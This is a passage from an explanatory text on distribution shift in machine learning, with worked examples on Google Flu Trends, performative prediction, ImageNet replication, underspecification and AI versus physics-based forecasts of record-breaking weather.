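When a disease is rare, a small error in the specificity can substantially change the estimate. If the true specificity were 91% instead of 90%, the same 11.6% of positive results would imply a prevalence of 3.2%. Another established method starts with a guess at the prevalence, rescales every predicted risk to match it, uses the average of the new risks as the next guess, and repeats. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) reports a method that consistently beat this one on two standard collections of small images.

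All of these methods assume that sick people look the same in both populations. This could easily be false if the first population consists of hospital patients and the second of people at a screening clinic, where the disease is usually at an earlier stage. If the test detects only 70% of these milder cases, the clinic gets 14 correct positive results and 98 false ones per 1,000 people, so the positive predictive value is 12.5%. The formula would give a prevalence of 1.5% instead of the true 2%, and no one could detect the mistake from the test results.

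### Concept shift

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) uses "concept shift" for any change in P(Y | X). Strictly, this includes label shift, since a positive test that once meant a 79% risk now means 16%. But a single factor corrects every prediction under label shift, while other changes in P(Y | X) have no such general correction. In those cases the old labels are out of date and inputs from the new environment aren't enough to determine the new ones, so somebody has to collect new labels or know from another source how the relation has changed.

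The kind of shift also depends on which inputs the model receives. When copying spread through the teacher's class, a high homework grade became weaker evidence that a student would pass, which was concept shift for the threshold rule. If the teacher had known who copied and used this as an input, the relation between the inputs and passing could have stayed the same, with only the mix of students changing. Leaving out a variable can therefore turn a shift that can be corrected without new labels into one that needs them.

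### Google Flu Trends

In November 2008, Google launched Google Flu Trends, which used searches to estimate the share of visits to US doctors that were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took one to two weeks to calculate this share from doctors' reports, while Google's estimates were ready in about a day. Google's engineers started with the 50 million most common searches and selected the 45 whose weekly counts best followed the CDC's figures between 2003 and 2007.

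In *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (2013), Olson, Konty and colleagues compared Google's flu estimates with official figures over ten flu seasons. They used R², the share of the variation in the official figures that a straight-line relation with Google's estimates explains. Nationally, R² fell from 0.91 in the period used to fit the model to 0.64 in later use. In New York City, it fell from 0.89 to 0.03.

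The worst errors came in two periods. The table shows national peaks in the share of visits and gives Google's total for illness above the normal seasonal level as a percentage of the official total.

| Period | Official peak | Google's peak | Google's total for excess illness, as % of official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009, original model | 2.7% | 1.5% | 3% |
| Autumn 2009, updated model | 7.7% | 7.1% | 74% |
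| Winter 2012–13, updated model | 6.1% | 10.6% | 268% |

In spring 2009 a new flu virus, H1N1, began to spread, and the original Google Flu Trends model missed almost all of the first wave. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by Google and CDC staff, found that people had changed what they searched for. Searches about flu complications and their symptoms had made up 48% of the original model's search volume. During the pandemic, people searched for bronchitis and pneumonia less than expected from the number of doctor visits, while searches for "symptoms of flu" kept pace with the official figures. This is concept shift, because the same number of pneumonia searches now corresponded to more flu-like illness.

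Google refitted the model in September 2009 on data that included the first wave. The new version used about 160 searches, most of them about flu itself, and followed the second wave fairly well. Cook and colleagues concluded that both versions had performed well before and during the pandemic, mostly because their estimates rose and fell with the official figures. Olson and colleagues objected that correlation is a poor measure of success here because it ignores the size of the estimates. They seem right, since R² was 0.90 in the winter of 2012–13 even though Google's total was more than two and a half times the official one.

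There are several explanations for that overestimate. *Week 1 Influenza Forecast for the 2012-2013 U.S. Season* (2013), written during the outbreak, blamed news coverage. It found that as public attention grew, Google's estimates rose relative to the CDC's in nearly every region examined. *Nowcasting economic and social data* (2014) proposed that people sometimes search because others are searching, not because they are ill. But news coverage cannot fully explain the overestimate, because Google's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. Google was also changing its search engine. It announced in June 2011 that it was suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 that it was offering possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. Both changes could have increased flu searches even if flu cases had not increased.

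Another explanation is that the model was flawed from the start. Among 50 million searches, some will match a few years of flu data by chance, and others will match because they are popular in winter. Cook and colleagues replied that the original model had done just as well on a flu season held out of the fitting. This is evidence against chance matches, but the held-out season was also an ordinary winter one, so the test could hardly distinguish searches about flu from searches that are just popular in winter. Outsiders cannot settle the question because Google never published the full list of searches.

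Whatever the cause, Google was slow to respond. Cook and colleagues had described annual updates, but *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) lists no revision between 2009 and August 2013. *Some models are useful, but for how long?* (2024) weighed the drawbacks of refitting against those of keeping the old model, and concluded that Google should ideally have refitted the model in 2008 or 2009, and definitely before 2011.

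Google ended the service in 2015, and it became a standard example of overconfidence in big data. Kandula and Shaman think this reputation is partly undeserved. The CDC's first figures each week are incomplete and contain errors, which earlier comparisons had ignored. Outside 2012–13, the mean squared error of Google's estimates was 2.5 times that of these first figures. In 2012–13, the error of Google's estimates was more than ten times as high as in any other season they studied. They corrected each new estimate using the CDC's figures and Google's own estimates from the previous three weeks, which cut the error by 44% in the other seasons and by 89% in 2012–13. In most seasons the corrected estimates were better than a projection from CDC data alone, but not in 2012–13.

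Google search data was therefore still informative, but only in combination with recent data on flu activity. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (2015) describes a later model that combines the two and keeps adjusting to changes in how people search. It outperformed every version of Google Flu Trends available at the time. *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (2025) continues this work, again with US flu as the test case.

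### When predictions change the outcome

Google altered its own data by improving its search engine, but predictions can also directly change the outcome they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a traffic service that predicts a quiet road and so attracts drivers to it. Suppose a forecast of ŷ minutes to cross a bridge leads to an actual time of 48 − 0.6ŷ minutes, because a longer forecast sends more drivers elsewhere. If the service forecasts 20 minutes, the crossing takes 36. If it then uses that result to forecast 36 minutes, the crossing takes 26.4.

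In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible because any authoritative forecast would change what people did. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied in 1954 that a forecast can take its own effect into account and still come true. They showed that such a forecast always exists if the outcome lies within fixed limits and depends continuously on the forecast. For the bridge, a forecast of 30 minutes comes true, because 48 − 0.6 × 30 = 30.

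Even when some forecast would come true, repeated updating may not reach it. If the traffic service keeps replacing its forecast with the latest crossing time, each error is 0.6 times the size of the one before, and the forecasts settle at 30. But suppose drivers react more strongly, so that the actual time is 66 − 1.2ŷ, where ŷ is the forecast. A forecast of 30 still comes true, but a service that starts at 20 goes on to forecast 42, 15.6 and 47.3, moving further from 30 each time.

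If a small change in a prediction can cause a jump in the outcome, there may be no forecast that stays accurate once people act on it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that the purpose of a medical prediction is often to prevent the illness it predicts. For example, patients might have a 40% risk of an illness without treatment and a 10% risk with it, and doctors might treat everyone whose predicted risk is at least 20%. A prediction of 40% then leads to treatment, which lowers the risk to 10%, while a prediction of 10% leaves patients untreated, so their risk is 40%. If developers retrain the model on each year's results, its predictions will alternate between 40% and 10%.

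Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however predictions influence the data. This accuracy is statistical and doesn't require each prediction to come true. He adds that such predictions are often undesirable. In the hospital example, a model could give a random third of patients a risk just under 20% and the others exactly 20%. On average, 20% of patients would then fall ill, as predicted, but a third of all patients would go untreated to make the predictions accurate.

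Economists face a related problem when governments use models to choose policies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that the relations economists find in past data depend on what people expect, and that people change their expectations when policy changes. This became known as the Lucas critique. For instance, suppose that unemployment is 5% when inflation is what people expect, and falls by half a point for each point of unexpected inflation. If people have long expected 2% inflation, the data will fit the equation

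$$\text{unemployment} = 6 - 0.5 \times \text{inflation}$$

A government that relies on this equation may hold inflation at 6% to get 3% unemployment. This will work only until people come to expect 6% inflation, after which unemployment will return to 5%. Lucas wanted economists to model what stays the same under a new policy, such as people's preferences and the available technology, though these may change too.

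Performative prediction brings this kind of feedback into machine learning. In the framework that Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020, the distribution of cases depends on the model in use. If θ stands for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution that results from using it, a model is performatively stable when

$$\theta_{PS} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \text{Risk}\big(\theta,\, D(\theta_{PS})\big)$$

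where Risk is the expected error of the model θ on the distribution given. A stable model is the best one for the data that its own use produces, so retraining gives no reason to change it. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable point if the distribution reacts weakly enough to changes in the model and the loss function is suitably curved. The traffic forecasts meet this condition when the factor is 0.6 but not when it is 1.2. The training losses of neural networks generally lack the necessary curvature, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

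A stable model may still be a poor one. Suppose a video platform predicts a click rate of θ and displays the video more prominently when θ is higher, so that the actual rate is 0.2 + 0.6θ. Retraining leads to a prediction of 0.5, which matches the actual rate and has a mean squared error of 0.25. If the platform instead predicted that everyone would click, 80% would do so and the error would be 0.20. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, because the platform lowers its error by making people more predictable. A low error after release therefore does not always show that the platform has learned more about its users.

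### Why more old data does not help

As with the blood test, more old data only bring a fitted model closer to the best one for the old environment. In the curve example, the unweighted line's error at deployment approaches 0.26 as the developer collects more cases. More old data would help if the model family included parabolas or if the developer weighted the cases correctly. Under label shift, more old data can make the estimates of sensitivity and specificity more precise, but the developer cannot learn the new prevalence from old data alone.

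After concept shift, old data can make a model less accurate. If developers pooled 10,000 records from the hospital with the good laboratory and 100 from the one with the poor laboratory, ordinary fitting would give the blood test a weight of 0.78, although the best weight at the poor laboratory is 0.2. Google's model could not have learned what people search for in a spring pandemic from more data on ordinary winters. When a model's own use causes the change, data from before its release cannot include people's reactions to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that even data collected after release generally don't show how a different model would perform once people reacted to it.

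## What a test score says about other environments

A held-out test measures a model's error in the environment that supplied the test cases. People who plan to use the model elsewhere want to know how accurate it will be there, or at least whether the model with the best test score will still be the best. Freiesleben and Zezulka call drawing either conclusion from the test score an extrapolation inference, and it needs assumptions beyond their three conditions for a held-out test.

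### A bound on the error in a new environment

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on a model's error in a new environment. Their theorem covers yes-or-no predictions. For any model h from a chosen family H,

$$R_{\text{new}}(h) \;\le\; R_{\text{old}}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d + \lambda$$

The first term on the right is the model's expected error in the old environment. The divergence d measures how much the inputs have changed, as far as this family of models is concerned. Any two models in the family disagree at some rate in the old environment and at some rate in the new one, and half the divergence is the largest change in that rate for any pair:

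$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,d = \max_{h,\,h' \in H} \Big| P_{\text{old}}\big(h(X) \ne h'(X)\big) - P_{\text{new}}\big(h(X) \ne h'(X)\big) \Big|$$

The last term, λ, belongs to the best single model for both environments, and is the sum of that model's errors in the two.

Suppose a melanoma model misclassifies 5% of the photographs at one clinic, half the divergence between this clinic and a new one is 10%, and the best single model misclassifies 1% at each, so λ is 2%. The melanoma model's error at the new clinic is then at most 5% + 10% + 2% = 17%. Whenever the melanoma model and the best single model disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most 5% + 1% = 6% of the photographs at the old clinic. The divergence between the clinics can raise this by at most 10 percentage points, so they disagree on at most 16% at the new clinic. The best single model is wrong on 1% of the photographs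 there, so the melanoma model is wrong on at most 17%.

Developers can roughly estimate the divergence without labels by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The better it does, the larger the divergence. They can't estimate λ this way, because it depends on the labels. Suppose the new clinic has the same kinds of patients and the same cameras, but records a harmless mole as 1 and a cancer as 0, the reverse of the old clinic's code. The photographs are indistinguishable, so the divergence is zero, but the melanoma model's error is now 95%. Any model's errors at the two clinics add up to 100%, so λ is 100%, and nobody could discover this from the photographs. Ben-David and colleagues observe that anyone with enough labels from the new environment to estimate λ accurately wouldn't need a model from elsewhere. In their own experiments, they assumed λ was negligible.

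The bound is also often too loose to be useful. The divergence depends on the pair of models whose disagreement changes most, and the model being tested may resemble neither. Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise which hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of images from each of NIH and Mount Sinai. For a family of networks that includes one this accurate, half the divergence is above 99.8%, so the bound allows an error of almost 100% at the second hospital, however well a model scored at the first.

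With real data the theorem needs a further term, because developers estimate the divergence from samples. For m unlabelled cases from each environment, and a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ, it is

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2v\ln(2m) + \ln(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

where v is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family is. Ben-David and colleagues classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative with a family whose VC dimension was 1,601, and had between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled reviews for each type of product. With 5,500 reviews and 95% confidence, this term alone is about 9.3, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.05 would take roughly 420 million reviews of each type.

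They acknowledged that they had far too little data for meaningful numbers, but the estimated divergence was still useful for comparisons. The more easily a linear classifier could tell reviews of one type of product from reviews of clothing, the worse a model trained on that product's reviews did on clothing reviews.

### A second test set for ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, such as goldfish and thrones. By 2019, researchers had been competing on it for almost ten years. That year, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made a new test set for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They collected candidate photographs from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied the original images, and used only those uploaded around the same time as the originals. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk,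 a marketplace for small online tasks, then viewed 48 photographs at a time and selected those that belonged to a given class.

At least ten workers judged each photograph, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The grids also contained photographs from the original test set, so Recht and colleagues had selection frequencies for those too. For each class, they drew ten new photographs whose selection frequencies followed the same distribution as the originals, and they checked the labels by hand, ending up with 10,000 photographs.

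Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 percentage points. The model with the best original score dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and Recht and colleagues put the loss at roughly five years of progress in the field. But the order of the models hardly changed. AlexNet, an early deep network, came 64th on both test sets. The original leader fell to third and the model in fourth place rose to first, but to one decimal place both scored 72.2%. A straight line described the results well:

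$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2\%$$

Chance could not explain the fall, because a test on 10,000 photographs is accurate to within about one point. Later models gained 1.1 points on the new photographs for every point they gained on the original test set. They should have gained less on the new photographs if researchers had tuned their models to the original test set over the years. Recht and colleagues note that this doesn't exclude tuning that inflated every model's score by the same amount.

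The remaining possible explanation was a difference between the photographs. Recht and colleagues made two more test sets from the same candidate photographs to see how much the selection mattered.

| How they chose the ten photographs for each class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original distribution | 73% | −11.8 points |
| From those with a selection frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
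| Those that workers selected most often | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from Flickr, and a researcher could have reported accuracy on any of them as "ImageNet accuracy". Yet accuracy varies by 14 points across the sets, which is more than the range of scores among all the networks newer than AlexNet that Recht and colleagues tested.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later explained most of the fall in accuracy. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how many people would select a photograph. Most Flickr candidates are poor examples of their class, so a candidate that nine out of ten workers select is more likely to have benefited from luck than an ImageNet photograph with the same result. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping many fair coins ten times each and keeping those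 that always land heads. The coins they keep are still fair, even though their record matches that of two-headed coins.

Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each photograph, and the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original photographs and 80.7% for the new ones. Correcting for this difference left only about 3.6 points (plus or minus 1.5) of the 11.7-point fall in accuracy unexplained.

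This helps explain the fall, but it's hardly reassuring for users. Careful researchers who were trying to copy an environment made the photographs slightly harder to classify without noticing, which lowered the models' scores by about eight points. A developer who takes a melanoma model to a new clinic has much less control over the cases.

### Accuracy on a line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, investigated how widely the straight-line pattern holds. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour rules to large neural networks, and tested them both on data like their training data and on data from a changed environment. In most cases the two accuracies followed

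$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy}) + v$$

where u and v are constants for that pair of environments. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and its inverse stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The line explained 99.6% of the variation for the new ImageNet test set and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. Changing a model's settings, training it for longer or giving it more data of the same kind moved it along the line but not off it.

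The Ben-David bound gives no reason to expect this, since it only limits how far the two errors can be apart. Recht and colleagues had suggested one way a line could arise. Suppose every photograph has a difficulty τ, which is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², and every model has a skill s. If a model is right with probability Φ(s − τ), its accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right)$$

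and the accuracies in two environments lie exactly on a line of the kind above. For example, let the variance be 1 and let the average difficulty rise from 0 to 0.5. A model with a skill of 1.5 falls from 85.6% to 76.0%, and a model with a skill of 0.5 falls from 63.8% to 50.0%. The better model stays ahead and loses less, as the better ImageNet models did. Recht and colleagues offered this as an illustration and not as the true explanation. It requires all models to find the same photographs hard, which is doubtful if some of them rely on a shortcut and others don't.

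Models with different training data may also follow different lines relating accuracy in the old environment to accuracy in the new one. Miller and colleagues found this with photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations, where networks first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained from scratch. When two models come from different groups, a higher score in the old environment is a poor guide to which will do better in the new one.

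Baek, Jiang and colleagues point out in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that the line helps developers choose between models. To estimate a model's accuracy in the new environment, though, developers also need to know u and v, which ordinarily takes labels from that environment. The paper also reports that where accuracies lie on a line, the rates at which pairs of neural networks agree with each other lie on nearly the same line. Measuring agreement takes no labels, so developers can use it to estimate u and v, but only where accuracies lie on a line.

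### Exceptions to the line

Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. One was Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, in which models must detect breast cancer that has spread. Among models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and scanned the tissue. Averaging each model type's accuracy over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Training on artificially altered copies of the images reduced it considerably but didn't eliminate it.

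The line can even slope downwards, as it does for the three models that used the blood test. The more accurate a model was at the hospital with the good laboratory, the less accurate it was at the one with the poor laboratory. Anyone who picked the model with the highest score at the first hospital would have picked the worst of the three for the second.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that wrong labels can have this effect if there are also enough nuisance features, which are inputs irrelevant to the answer. A flexible model can fit a wrong label by using an irrelevant detail of that case. This may do little harm until such details change.

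Downward slopes seemed rare in practice, so many researchers concluded that harmful shortcuts were rare too. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* disputes this, arguing that popular benchmarks leave out the shifts that would make shortcuts harmful. The same objection came up over invariant risk minimisation. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked inside the benchmarks for failures caused by shortcuts. They trained hundreds or thousands of models on each dataset, then used an algorithm to search the new environment's cases for subsets where models that scored higher in the old environment did worse.

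On wildlife photographs from a new location, the correlation between models' accuracy on the original data and on the new data was 0.89 overall but −0.77 in a subset of about 1,000 photographs. Many of the animals in that subset were partly hidden or appeared in infrared images. On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 overall but −0.60 in a subset of 55,000 of the 71,433 images. Models that improved overall got worse for patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs.

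An algorithm that searches for negative correlations may find chance patterns, so Salaudeen and colleagues confirmed each subset on models not used in the search. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the most frequently misclassified images showed almost none, so the method was not just picking hard cases. This is fairly strong evidence that models do worse on some groups of patients as their average accuracy improves. It is weaker evidence about how large those groups are, because the new models were tested on the same selected images. The size also varied a lot between datasets. In one where models trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons had to classify sketches, the largest subset with a negative correlation contained only 6% of the sketches.

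### Results on newer models

Recent studies of language models suggest that success under one kind of shift is a poor guide to success under another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2026) further trained models from three openly available families on a small number of examples of one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They tested the models on seven other datasets for the same kind of task. The largest OPT model they tested, with 30 billion parameters, scored 96.1% on the dataset it had learned from and 86.0% on one of the others, but only 49.7% on another, where guessing gives 50%.

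Boglioni and colleagues also followed each model through its training and removed the part of its scores on new datasets that its score on the original dataset could predict. If some versions of a model were more robust overall, those that did unexpectedly well on one new dataset should tend to do unexpectedly well on the others. The researchers found no such general pattern. For one pair of datasets, the correlation was −0.87 in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 model and 0.48 in the 13-billion-parameter model. SmolLM, the newest family, was more consistent on average.

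These results don't contradict the line, because Boglioni and colleagues removed the effect of the original score. Before that, the models with the best original scores generally had the best scores elsewhere too.

*Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares eight models that answer questions about visual material and reports that a second measurement can separate models with similar scores. Among pairs within one percentage point of each other in accuracy, the model whose reasoning steps stayed closer to what it had been shown degraded 4–7% less on shifted data. The sample is small, and differences in the models' training data could explain some of this result.

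Neither study covers the largest commercial models of 2026. Outsiders seldom know what data those models were trained on, so they often can't tell which test represents the old environment and which represents the new one.

### Underspecification

Alexander D'Amour and colleagues argued in 2022 that models trained in the same way can differ greatly despite having equal test scores. They called the problem underspecification because the training data and the test score together do not determine which model a developer will get. In one experiment, they trained copies of an image network that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The copies' accuracy was almost identical on ordinary ImageNet photographs but varied much more on pixelated ones.

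In a more extreme example from 2019, Thomas McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences. On pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

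This can happen in the blood test example if software at the training hospital copies each test result into two columns of the patient's record. A model can then give a weight of 0.8 to either column, or divide it between them, and make the same predictions at this hospital. Because the columns are identical, each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the final division depends on the model's random starting weights.

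At a second hospital, the first column contains results from a good laboratory (s = 0.25) and the second contains results from a poor one (s = 4), with independent errors. If a and b are the weights on the two columns and add up to 0.8, the model's expected squared error there is

$$0.04 + 0.25a^2 + 4b^2$$

This is 0.20 with all the weight on the first column, 0.72 with the weight split equally between the columns, and 2.60 with all of it on the second. No held-out test at the training hospital could have distinguished these models, however many patients it included. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, make the related point that randomly splitting a single dataset can leave the same artefact in both halves.

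Žliobaitė's *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) is about learned models used as measuring instruments. Two thermometers with learned calibration might both pass a standard accuracy test yet disagree by an amount that depends on the temperature. Žliobaitė proposes checking whether all the models that a training procedure could reasonably have produced give the same measurement, instead of testing only one.

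Before using a model in a new environment, developers can train several copies and compare their predictions on unlabelled cases from that environment. If two copies disagree about 30% of a new clinic's photographs, at least one copy is wrong about each of those photographs, so the worse copy is wrong about at least 15% of the full set. Agreement is less informative, because the copies may all have learned the same shortcut.

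### Ranking models and predicting accuracy

Models' ranking on one test usually carries over to other environments better than their accuracy does. Every model scored more than ten points lower on the new ImageNet photographs, but the order stayed almost the same. Even slight differences in how the photographs were chosen changed the scores by up to 14 points. A developer who has scores from only one test should therefore not promise the same accuracy elsewhere, but can reasonably start with the model that scored highest.

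The ranking also becomes unreliable when the models differ in how much they rely on something that changes between environments, as at Camelyon17's new hospital. It means little when the scores are nearly equal, when the models learned from different kinds of data, or when the people who matter most are a small part of the test set. Without labels from the new environment, developers may not be able to tell whether any of these problems applies.

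Finding out which of two models is more accurate can take fewer labels than estimating the accuracy of either. If two melanoma models disagree about 100 of 1,000 new photographs from a clinic, a doctor needs to label only those 100 to compare the models on the whole set. If one model is right about 70 of them, it is ahead by 40 correct answers, or four percentage points. These labels don't determine either model's accuracy, because both models could be wrong about any number of the other 900 photographs. By Hoeffding's inequality, labelling 738 photographs chosen at random from all those the clinic takes is enough to estimate a model's accuracy there to within five percentage points with 95% confidence.

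## Learned patterns compared with physical laws

Labels from the new environment are the best guide to a model's accuracy there, but nobody can collect them for a heatwave that hasn't happened yet. Forecasters of unprecedented weather therefore have to choose a model on other grounds. They can use one built on the physical equations of the atmosphere or one fitted to past weather. The physical model seems more likely to stay accurate when the temperature passes an old record, because its equations stay the same.

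### Two ways to compute a forecast

A physics-based forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, which combines recent observations with an earlier forecast. A computer divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses equations for motion, heat and moisture to calculate how each cell will change over the next few minutes. It then repeats the calculation from the new state until it reaches the forecast date. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) describes HRES, the high-resolution model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). HRES has cells about 9 km across and 137 vertical levels, and it forecasts up to ten days ahead.

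A learned forecast usually starts from the same kind of estimate but uses a neural network instead of the equations. GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, predicts the weather six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as the input for the next six hours. Its developers trained it on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made by combining old observations with an earlier version of its physics model. A learned model can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor, while a physics-based model needs a supercomputer.

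### Record-breaking weather

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared HRES with GraphCast and two other learned models, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. For every land cell outside Antarctica and every calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and highest wind speed in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017. Anything beyond those values in 2018 or 2020 counted as a record, so an unusually mild January day could be a heat record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. A single heatwave could account for thousands of these, because the study counted records separately for each cell and at each of two times a day.

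Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times (the lead time is how far ahead a forecast looks). All three learned models had smaller wind errors than HRES at nearly all lead times. For record heat, cold and wind, though, HRES had the smallest errors at almost every lead time, and its advantage was greatest at short ones. The pattern was the same for the 2018 records, but that comparison excluded FuXi, whose forecasts were available only for 2020.

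The learned models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. They predicted temperatures too low for heat records and too high for cold ones, as if each place had a soft limit near its old record. HRES's error hardly grew with the margin for cold records, and HRES only slightly underestimated extreme heat and wind. The learned models also predicted too few records and tended to miss the same ones.

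Zhang and colleagues concluded that the learned models have a structural problem with extrapolation. A new record is a covariate shift in which the old data contain nothing comparable, at least for that place and month. In a talk about the study, they illustrated the danger with several neural networks that fitted the same curve almost perfectly between −2 and 2 but behaved arbitrarily outside that range.

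The same talk summarised earlier case studies, which had mixed results. Learned models predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones better than HRES, but made larger errors in the storms' intensity than operational physics-based forecasts. They forecast the North American winter storm of 2021 well, but did worse than HRES on that year's heatwave in the Pacific Northwest. GraphCast also predicted the unprecedented rainfall in Dubai in 2024, possibly because a model trained on global data can learn from similar weather elsewhere.

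### Whether extrapolation is to blame

A model can underestimate record-breaking events even when it extrapolates correctly. Developers train models such as GraphCast to minimise squared error, which rewards predicting the average of the possible outcomes. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the record* that even an ideal forecast of the average will underestimate events selected for being extreme.

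Suppose tomorrow's temperature, measured from the normal for the date, is Y = m + e. Forecasters can work out m from today's weather but can't predict e. The two are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 9 and 1. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is then m. But the hottest days tend to be days on which e was high too, so the average forecast for days that turn out to have a temperature of y is

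$$\mathbb{E}[m \mid Y = y] = \frac{9}{9+1}\,y = 0.9y$$

If the old record is 8 degrees above normal, the forecast is on average 0.8 degrees too low on days that just reach it and 1.2 degrees too low on days that beat it by 4 degrees. This error grows linearly with the margin. The forecast also predicts records only about two thirds as often as they occur. It has both of these faults even though it is the best possible forecast of the average.

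This explains the form of the learned models' errors, but not HRES's advantage. HRES calculates one possible course of the weather, which in this example means predicting m + e′, where e′ is a random error independent of e. Such a forecast predicts the right number of records, but on record days it is also too low by an average of 0.8 degrees or more, and its squared error is larger than that of m. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, suggest that HRES has a lower error on records because a single run doesn't shrink towards the average. The example suggests that this can't be the whole explanation.

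Another reason is that HRES predicts too many heat records. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared it with three learned models on the weather of 2022 in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* The learned models included Aurora, which is newer than the other two. Zhongwei Zhang also led the record study. The table converts their results into numbers of forecasts for every 100 heat records that occurred, combining lead times from one to ten days.

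| Model | Records predicted | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES generally had the lowest average error on days when a record occurred, but that measure ignores the last column. Biegert and colleagues also used a score that covers all days and penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. On that score, HRES did much worse than all the learned models at longer lead times. Which model is better therefore depends on how much misses and false alarms harm the user, as with the fire alarms in the two Danish houses. A city that can open cooling centres cheaply might well prefer HRES. HRES also missed fewer cold and wind records than the learned models while predicting about the right number of them, so overprediction doesn't fully explain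 its results.

The choice of reference data also matters. Zhang and colleagues measured most of the learned models' errors against ERA5, and HRES's errors against the analyses that its forecasts start from. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid and measured every model against the same data. For temperature records selected from ERA5, all three learned models had smaller errors than HRES two days ahead when measured against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when measured against its own analyses. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors than the learned models with either reference.

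Zhang and colleagues had anticipated some of these objections. They tested versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that start from ECMWF's analyses, and compared their forecasts and those of HRES with the same analyses. In a second check, they looked only at cases where GraphCast and HRES both predicted a record, which avoids selecting events by their outcome. HRES performed better in both checks. But the first used HRES's own analyses as the standard, and Van Velthoven and colleagues found that the models' ranking for heat still depended on the standard when both had correctly predicted a record.

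### Newer learned models

The three learned models in the record study each produce a single forecast. Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher outside the study, said they belong to an older generation (Tandon, 2026, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*). Newer models produce an ensemble, a set of possible forecasts, so they can assign a probability to a record even if the average forecast stays below it.

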